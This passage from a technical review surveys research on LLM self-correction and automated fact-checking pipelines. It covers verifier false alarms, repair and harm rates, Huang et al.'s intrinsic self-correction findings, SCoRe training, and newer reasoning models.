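Of the 49 genuine errors in final answers, the correction step introduced 17 (35%). Another 26 were hallucinations that it failed to fix.

Much of the damage comes from wrong verdicts by the verifier. It refuted 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guideline, and rewriting turned 15 of them into errors and weakened 17 more. Rewriting fully corrected 38 of the 59 true hallucinations, so it introduced about two errors for every five it fixed.

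Checking again after the rewrite doesn't solve this, because the same verifier does the checking. The loop ended with no refuted claims in 85% to 95% of cases, but a claim can pass because it became vaguer or because the verifier missed the error on the second check. Labels can also keep changing between rounds. In *VERGE* (2026), a similar loop for finding cancer symptoms in clinical notes, 16.1% of the claims sent for refinement were still switching labels after five rounds.

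A second verifier could filter out some of the false alarms. Masimov and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same passages for the 606 refuted claims and for 300 accepted ones. The two verifiers agreed 74.2% of the time. By chance alone they would have agreed about 47.8% of the time, which gives a Cohen's kappa of

κ = (0.742 − 0.478) / (1 − 0.478) ≈ 0.505

where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed on 96% of the accepted claims but only 63% of the refuted ones.

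Rewriting only the claims that both models refuted would raise precision from 47% to 61%, but it would miss 50 of the 284 true hallucinations. *PanCanBench* (2026), which tests models' knowledge of pancreatic cancer, uses the same rule for grading and counts an error only when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both find one. However, agreement between two models doesn't prove that a claim is false. GPT-5.4 also refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the audit had labeled verifier errors, so either the stronger model repeated nearly half of the weaker one's mistakes or some of the audit labels are wrong. The clinician confirmed only the labels for true hallucinations.

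Disagreement also helps decide what a person should review. Among accepted claims, three of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. Each final answer cost less than two cents, so extra checks are affordable.

### The oncology pipeline

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest earlier system, which is for cancer care. GPT-4o receives passages from the guidelines before it drafts an answer, and the system then retrieves new passages to check each claim. The verifier can label a claim only TRUE or FALSE, even when the passages don't settle the matter. GPT-4o corrects each claim marked FALSE in up to three rounds, then rewrites the whole answer.

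Medically trained reviewers graded the results, shown here in percent:

| Questions | Wrong claims caught | Flagged claims that were wrong | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used for tuning | 78 | 66 | 20 | 8 |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 47 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Real cases from a tumor board | 46 | 85 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Neurology | 52 | 86 | 7.7 | 3 |

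Outside the tuning set, the verifier missed about half of the wrong claims, not much better than in cardiology. Its precision was far higher, although the 100% figure comes from a set where it flagged something in only seven of 60 answers. The "80% hallucination detection rate" in the abstract is for a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning set. GPT-4o detected 50% of hallucinations on the tuning set and 25% in the tumor board cases.

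Vladika and colleagues chose a prompt that catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, because the rewriting step can dismiss a false alarm. This mostly worked with GPT-4o, which made none of the wrongly flagged claims false on three of the sets and 17% of them false on the tumor board cases. In the cardiology study, rewriting made 15 of 75 wrongly flagged claims (20%) false. One likely reason is that the oncology rewriter receives the retrieved passages, which can show that a claim was right, whereas the cardiology rewriter receives only the verifier's one-sentence reason for refuting it. The choice of model also matters, since Llama 3 70B made half of its wrongly flagged claims false in the oncology pipeline.

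The whole process uses about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as writing the first answer, and the improvement doesn't always justify this. On AMEGA, a benchmark that scores answers against preset medical criteria, fact-checking raised GPT-4o's score by 1.1 points, while prompting the model to criticize and revise its own answer raised it by 2.9. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, fact-checking added 4.4 points and self-criticism added 0.8. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and a fuller answer may meet more criteria without being more accurate.

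### SERC: fewer searches

To save money on searches, the pipeline in *SERC* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) writes one query per sentence instead of one per claim. It still gives each claim its own verdict, then rewrites contradicted claims and deletes those for which it finds no evidence.

Before checking any claims, SERC compares the subject of the draft with the search results and starts again if they don't match. Without this step, a draft that mistook the Brazilian ornithologist Fernando da Costa Novaes for a footballer became a biography of an "ornithologist and former attacking midfielder".

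These are the results for biographies by Llama-3-8B. Multiplying the FActScore by the number of claims gives the approximate counts in the third and fourth columns.

| Method | FActScore | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 59.8 | 14.3 | 9.6 | – |
| CoVe, from memory | 55.5 | 9.6 | 7.7 | – |
| CoVe with search | 72.7 | 12.9 | 4.8 | 21,994 |
| RARR | 80.0 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 29,658 |
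| SERC | 85.7 | 15.9 | 2.7 | 39,492 |

SERC had the highest precision, but RARR left more supported claims in the text and used a quarter fewer tokens. RARR tends to keep claims it can't verify, and some of those are true. Which method is better depends on how much harm a false claim does. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, SERC had both higher precision and more supported claims. CoVe without search lowered the FActScore of both models, which is further evidence, this time from factual text, against relying on a model's memory.

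Kim and colleagues report that grouping the queries used 45.6% fewer tokens than searching for every claim. That test covered only 20 biographies, yet its score and token count for SERC are identical to those from the main experiment. The two token counts being compared probably come from different sets of biographies, so the exact reduction is doubtful.

### Missing evidence and misread evidence

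A verdict can be wrong because the search failed or because the verifier misread what it found. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by having a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, check 293 claims twice. The model first searched small collections of evidence that human annotators had selected, then the full sources, either all of Wikipedia or large archives of web pages.

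With the small collections, the system got 62 claims wrong for which the annotators had found evidence. In 56 of those cases, the verifier had all of that evidence. One claim stated that Labor Day is *incapable* of honoring workers' contributions. The verifier correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted this, but then gave the verdict "supported". Eight of the ten models that Pavlíček and colleagues tested contradicted themselves in a similar way. All ten also declined to decide on some claims that the annotators considered settled, at rates from 8% to 38%. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) lists other errors that a small verifier makes, such as accepting a claim because it shares words with the source, or confusing negations and dates.

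With the full sources, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. On the Wikipedia claims, the drop came from those that Wikipedia doesn't settle, where the system went from 49 right out of 65 to 14. It got 101 of the 128 claims with evidence right in both conditions, so missing evidence explains little of the drop. Once the verifier could find pages on the same subject, it nearly always gave a definite verdict on the unsettled claims. In a correction pipeline, it would then approve or rewrite claims on evidence that doesn't settle them.

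Much of the evidence on real-world claims from the web was missing. Only 39 of 99 claims had all of their annotator-cited pages in the archives. An agent that chose its own searches was not clearly better than a single search, though it used about eight to 11 model calls per claim instead of about one.

Retrieved evidence can also be outdated or irrelevant. Gao and colleagues describe a draft that said California produces the most peaches. Searching for that sentence returned an article that made the same claim, while searching for the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article that named South Carolina. In another case, RARR changed the network that aired the 1980s series *In the Heat of the Night* from NBC to MeTV because it had retrieved a page about reruns.

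When sources conflict, the verifier has to choose between them. It can also find a conflict where there is none, as when FacTool treated two figures for Jupiter's density, 1.33 and 1.326 grams per cubic centimeter, as contradictory. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, argue that a verifier relying on one search source is limited by that source's gaps and its ranking of results. Their pipeline combines the original article, Wikipedia and the open web, and has two models from different companies vote on each claim.

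Even a correct edit can leave an answer wrong if other statements depend on the old fact. RARR checked an argument that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and can therefore count to five on one hand. It corrected the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged.

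## Correcting reasoning without outside feedback: Huang et al. and later tests

The simplest way to check an answer is to have the model that wrote it review it and try again without external feedback, which is called intrinsic self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this method on reasoning problems in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and found that it usually made the answers worse.

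Each test used three prompts, which asked the model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review. The model could repeat the last two steps once, for a total of five calls. The questions came from GSM8K (1,319 grade-school math problems), CommonSenseQA (1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (100 questions that require combining several facts, which the models answered from memory).

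Huang and colleagues first ran the loop with oracle labels, so that it stopped as soon as the model had the right answer. They then removed the labels and let the model decide whether to change its answer. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model and test | First answer | With oracle labels | No labels, one round | No labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
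| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Huang et al. ran only GPT-3.5 on the full test sets. To save money, they gave the other models 200 questions per test, or 100 for HotpotQA. GPT-4's drop on GSM8K therefore amounts to 13 questions, and its drop on CommonSenseQA to four. But GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 70B also lost accuracy on both tests they took, and Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K.

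In one GSM8K problem, a woman has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because some won't come. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 allowed for the no-shows twice and answered $18, then corrected this to $24 on review. In another problem, a man eats two yogurts a day, and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that 30 days of yogurt cost $75, then wrote that it had made a mistake and switched to a wrong answer.

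The review prompt in these examples included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which suggests that there are some. More neutral wording reduced GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy less. With the best prompt, the model lost half a percentage point on GSM8K, or one question out of 200. Llama 2 still lost at least 20 points with every prompt, so the wording explains only part of the problem.

### Three objections to earlier results

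Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues argue that these came from the way the experiments were set up.

Two well-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, used oracle labels to decide when to stop revising. With labels, the model revises only wrong answers, so revision can't lower accuracy. The gains may not require much reasoning. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that guessed randomly among the untried options would fix about half of the wrong answers in two attempts. This would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it achieved by revising with labels.

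Other comparisons did not account for the number of responses each method generated. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read and criticize each other's answers. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 debating for two rounds produced nine responses and scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But self-consistency, which takes the most common of several independent answers, scored 82.5% with three responses and 88.2% with nine, the same number that debate used.

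A weak first prompt can also make correction look useful. In one test from *Self-Refine*, another early paper on self-correction, the model had to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt made this requirement clear. In Huang and colleagues' rerun with GPT-3.5, correction raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated this requirement clearly in the first prompt, the first answer covered 81.8%, and correction lowered this to 75.1%.

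### When revision helps

Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *r* the repair rate (the share of wrong answers that revision makes right) and *h* the harm rate (the share of right answers that it makes wrong). Then:

accuracy after revision = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah

Revision helps only if (1 − *a*)*r* > *ah*, or equivalently *a* < *r* / (*r* + *h*). An oracle label sets *h* to zero.

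This condition is harder to meet when the first answers are more accurate. GPT-4 scored 95.5% on GSM8K, so at a harm rate of 1%, its repair rate must exceed 0.955 × 0.01 / 0.045, or about 21%. GPT-3.5 scored 75.9%, so at the same harm rate, its repair rate must exceed only about 3%.

GPT-4's accuracy fell by 6.5 points, so it must have changed at least 6.8% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Fixing every answer that was originally wrong would have added only 4.5 points, which is not enough to offset that loss.

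### Why Chain-of-Verification is different

CoVe reduced hallucinations without external feedback. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because CoVe's check questions are short and factual, and in its better versions the model answers them without seeing its draft. In their tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to judge a whole chain of reasoning with their own answer in view, which is closer to CoVe's joint version, the weakest one. CoVe could also improve a list by deleting a doubtful name, but this doesn't help with a math problem, which needs an answer.

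Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar view in their 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* Excluding experiments with oracle labels or weak first prompts, they found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. They treat CoVe as an exception because a list splits into parts that are much easier to check than to produce. They found better evidence for correction with reliable external feedback or large-scale training, though many of the training methods needed over 100,000 examples.

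The objection about oracle labels doesn't apply to CoVe, which uses no labels, but the other two objections might. CoVe can take dozens of prompts, but its gains on lists are measured against a single draft. On biographies, SelfCheckGPT, which also uses several responses, reached higher precision than CoVe, though by deleting more. A first prompt asking only for names the model was sure of might also have achieved some of the gain on lists.

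Kamoi and colleagues extend the objection about weak first answers to pipelines that use search. A pipeline such as RARR searches only when correcting a draft, although it could have searched before writing one. Its results show that the final answer is better than the draft, but not that correction improves on the best draft the system could have written.

### Finding errors and fixing them

Self-correction could fail because a model doesn't notice its errors or because it can't fix them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested error finding and error correction separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking objects as people swap them. Human annotators marked the first mistake in most solutions, and a program did so for the rest.

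GPT-4 did best of the five models, but it located the mistake, or correctly found none, only 52.9% of the time. The annotators had no special expertise, yet they agreed with each other almost perfectly. Asking a model about every step separately also produced more false alarms on correct solutions, probably because each extra question gives the model another chance to report an error that isn't there.

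To test whether PaLM 2 could correct a mistake once it was located, Tyen and colleagues told the model where the mistake was and had it write a different step there, then continue from that point. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when they picked the step at random. It also changed up to 11% of the right answers to wrong ones. Some of the right answers had a mistake in the reasoning.

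On the object-tracking puzzles, the repair rate was 43.9% and the harm rate was 6.7%. By the break-even condition, revision would help a model only if its first answers were less than about 87% accurate. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model at 50% would rise to 68.6%, while one at 99% would fall to 92.8%. So even a perfect error finder doesn't guarantee a gain. The harm rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 45 right answers.

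A model may also treat an error differently depending on where the error appears to come from. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false step, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's own reasoning. They kept the cases where the model continued without correcting it, then asked the model to audit its work. In some conditions, they also showed the model the false step again, labeled as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory.

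Llama 3.3 70B never flagged the false arithmetic as wrong when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so 87% of the time when the same text also appeared as a memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the outside labels significantly raised this rate, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 problems. In a test on Qwen2.5 72B, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only about 7 points, so repetition alone doesn't explain the effect.

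But the final answers hardly improved. The models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. Presenting a draft as someone else's text may therefore help a pipeline that needs a list of errors, but these results provide little evidence that it makes the corrected answer more accurate.

### Training a model to revise

Training can reduce the harm rate. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Gemini models to answer a problem twice. Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on its own attempts. SCoRe needs known answers only during training.

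If training rewards only right answers, the model can learn to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. SCoRe therefore trains the model in two stages. Stage one trains the second answer while keeping the first answer close to the original model's. Stage two trains both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

The table compares SCoRe with two simpler ways of training on MATH, a set of competition problems. All figures are percentages of all problems.

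| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Imitating pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Kumar and colleagues describe this as a 15.6-point gain in self-correction, the difference between losing 11.2 points and gaining 4.4. Nearly all of the gain comes from SCoRe changing far fewer right answers to wrong ones than the untrained model did. It corrected only slightly more wrong answers.

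### Which tasks benefit

The largest later comparison is more favorable to self-correction. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, introduced CorrectBench, which tests 11 methods on common sense, mathematics and code, with about 100 questions per dataset. Averaged over several models, CoVe raised accuracy from 86.5% to 92.2% on GSM8K and from 18.6% to 37.4% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. It slightly lowered accuracy on CommonSenseQA. Reflexion without tools did much worse, lowering accuracy on GSM8K to 67.6%.

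The GPQA result calls for caution because the starting score of 18.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing on questions that normally have four options. This suggests a problem with the first prompt or with how the benchmark extracted answers. Tie and colleagues also report CoVe's gain as 18.9 points in their table but 23.2 in their text. They don't compare the methods with self-consistency, so the objection about extra compute still applies.

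CorrectBench also measured CoVe's repair and harm rates with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combining them with the model's first-answer scores gives the change in accuracy that each test should show:

| Test | First answer right (%) | Repair rate (%) | Harm rate (%) | Implied change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3 | 31.6 | 8.1 | +18.8 |
| AQUA (algebra) | 81.3 | 36.0 | 8.0 | +0.2 |
| HotpotQA | 88.3 | 52.1 | 6.7 | +0.2 |

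CoVe had its highest repair rate and lowest harm rate on HotpotQA, but it gained almost nothing there because so few of the initial answers were wrong.

Tasks also differ in how easy an answer is to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on SAT problems, which ask for values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but simple to check. After one revision, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large and from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

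On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, revision looked more like guessing again. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but it answered only 2.5% of the questions correctly both times, compared with about 1.5% if its second answers had been unrelated to its first. Stav and colleagues did not test self-consistency either, so some of the gains may come from having another attempt.

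The effect of self-correction also depends on the number of rounds. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models up to five chances to revise, using the same questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form. One set contained questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. Open-ended answers improved in the first round or two, but then the models increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. Multiple-choice answers were more stable, but the models rarely corrected a wrong first choice.

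Since revision helps some answers and harms others, a pipeline could revise selectively. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested this with 29 open models. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. In a separate test on BoolQ, all five revision prompts lowered average accuracy, and the neutral prompt lowered it the least.

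Zhang then trained small classifiers to use features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to decide whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But on the causal test, Qwen3-Coder-30B gained 27.6 points from revising every answer and none from revising selectively. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory because the records don't establish that all of them came from separate test data.

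One of Zhang's largest gains also shows the problem of weak first answers. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K after revision, but Tie and colleagues measured the same model at 81.6% without any correction.

### Does the 2023 finding still hold?

Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are much better at finding errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) repeated Tyen and colleagues' test with several of these models. OpenAI's o3 found the first mistake in about 84% of solutions on average, with a range of 64% to 92% across puzzles. Von Recum and colleagues compare this with GPT-4's average of about 40%, although GPT-4 reached 53% with Tyen and colleagues' best prompt.

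They also interrupted nine open reasoning models partway through math, science and logic problems and inserted errors, such as a false mathematical fact. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after expressing doubt with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the reasoning. However, the test included only problems that every model had already solved, so it doesn't show that the models can catch the errors that make them fail.

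A separate review after the final answer adds less. In CorrectBench, extra correction changed DeepSeek-V3's scores little on most tests. Tie and colleagues class it as a reasoning model. QwQ-32B improved more, but its original scores were suspiciously low, including 19.9% on a coding test where DeepSeek-V3 scored 91.7%. In Zhang's study, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong GSM8K answers but changed 31 correct ones to wrong ones, although many of its reasoning traces had hit a length limit.

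Gemini Pro, the strongest model that Stav and colleagues tested, improved on every task. Its score rose from 97% to 100% on SAT problems, but only from 34.2% to 35.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, where it corrected 10.6% of all answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong.

The claim that language models cannot correct their own reasoning is therefore out of date. Reasoning models routinely do so before answering. But the advice against asking a model to review its answer without new information still seems sound for most tasks, unless the answer is easy to check. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models probably make fewer errors when revising, but they also have fewer wrong answers to fix.
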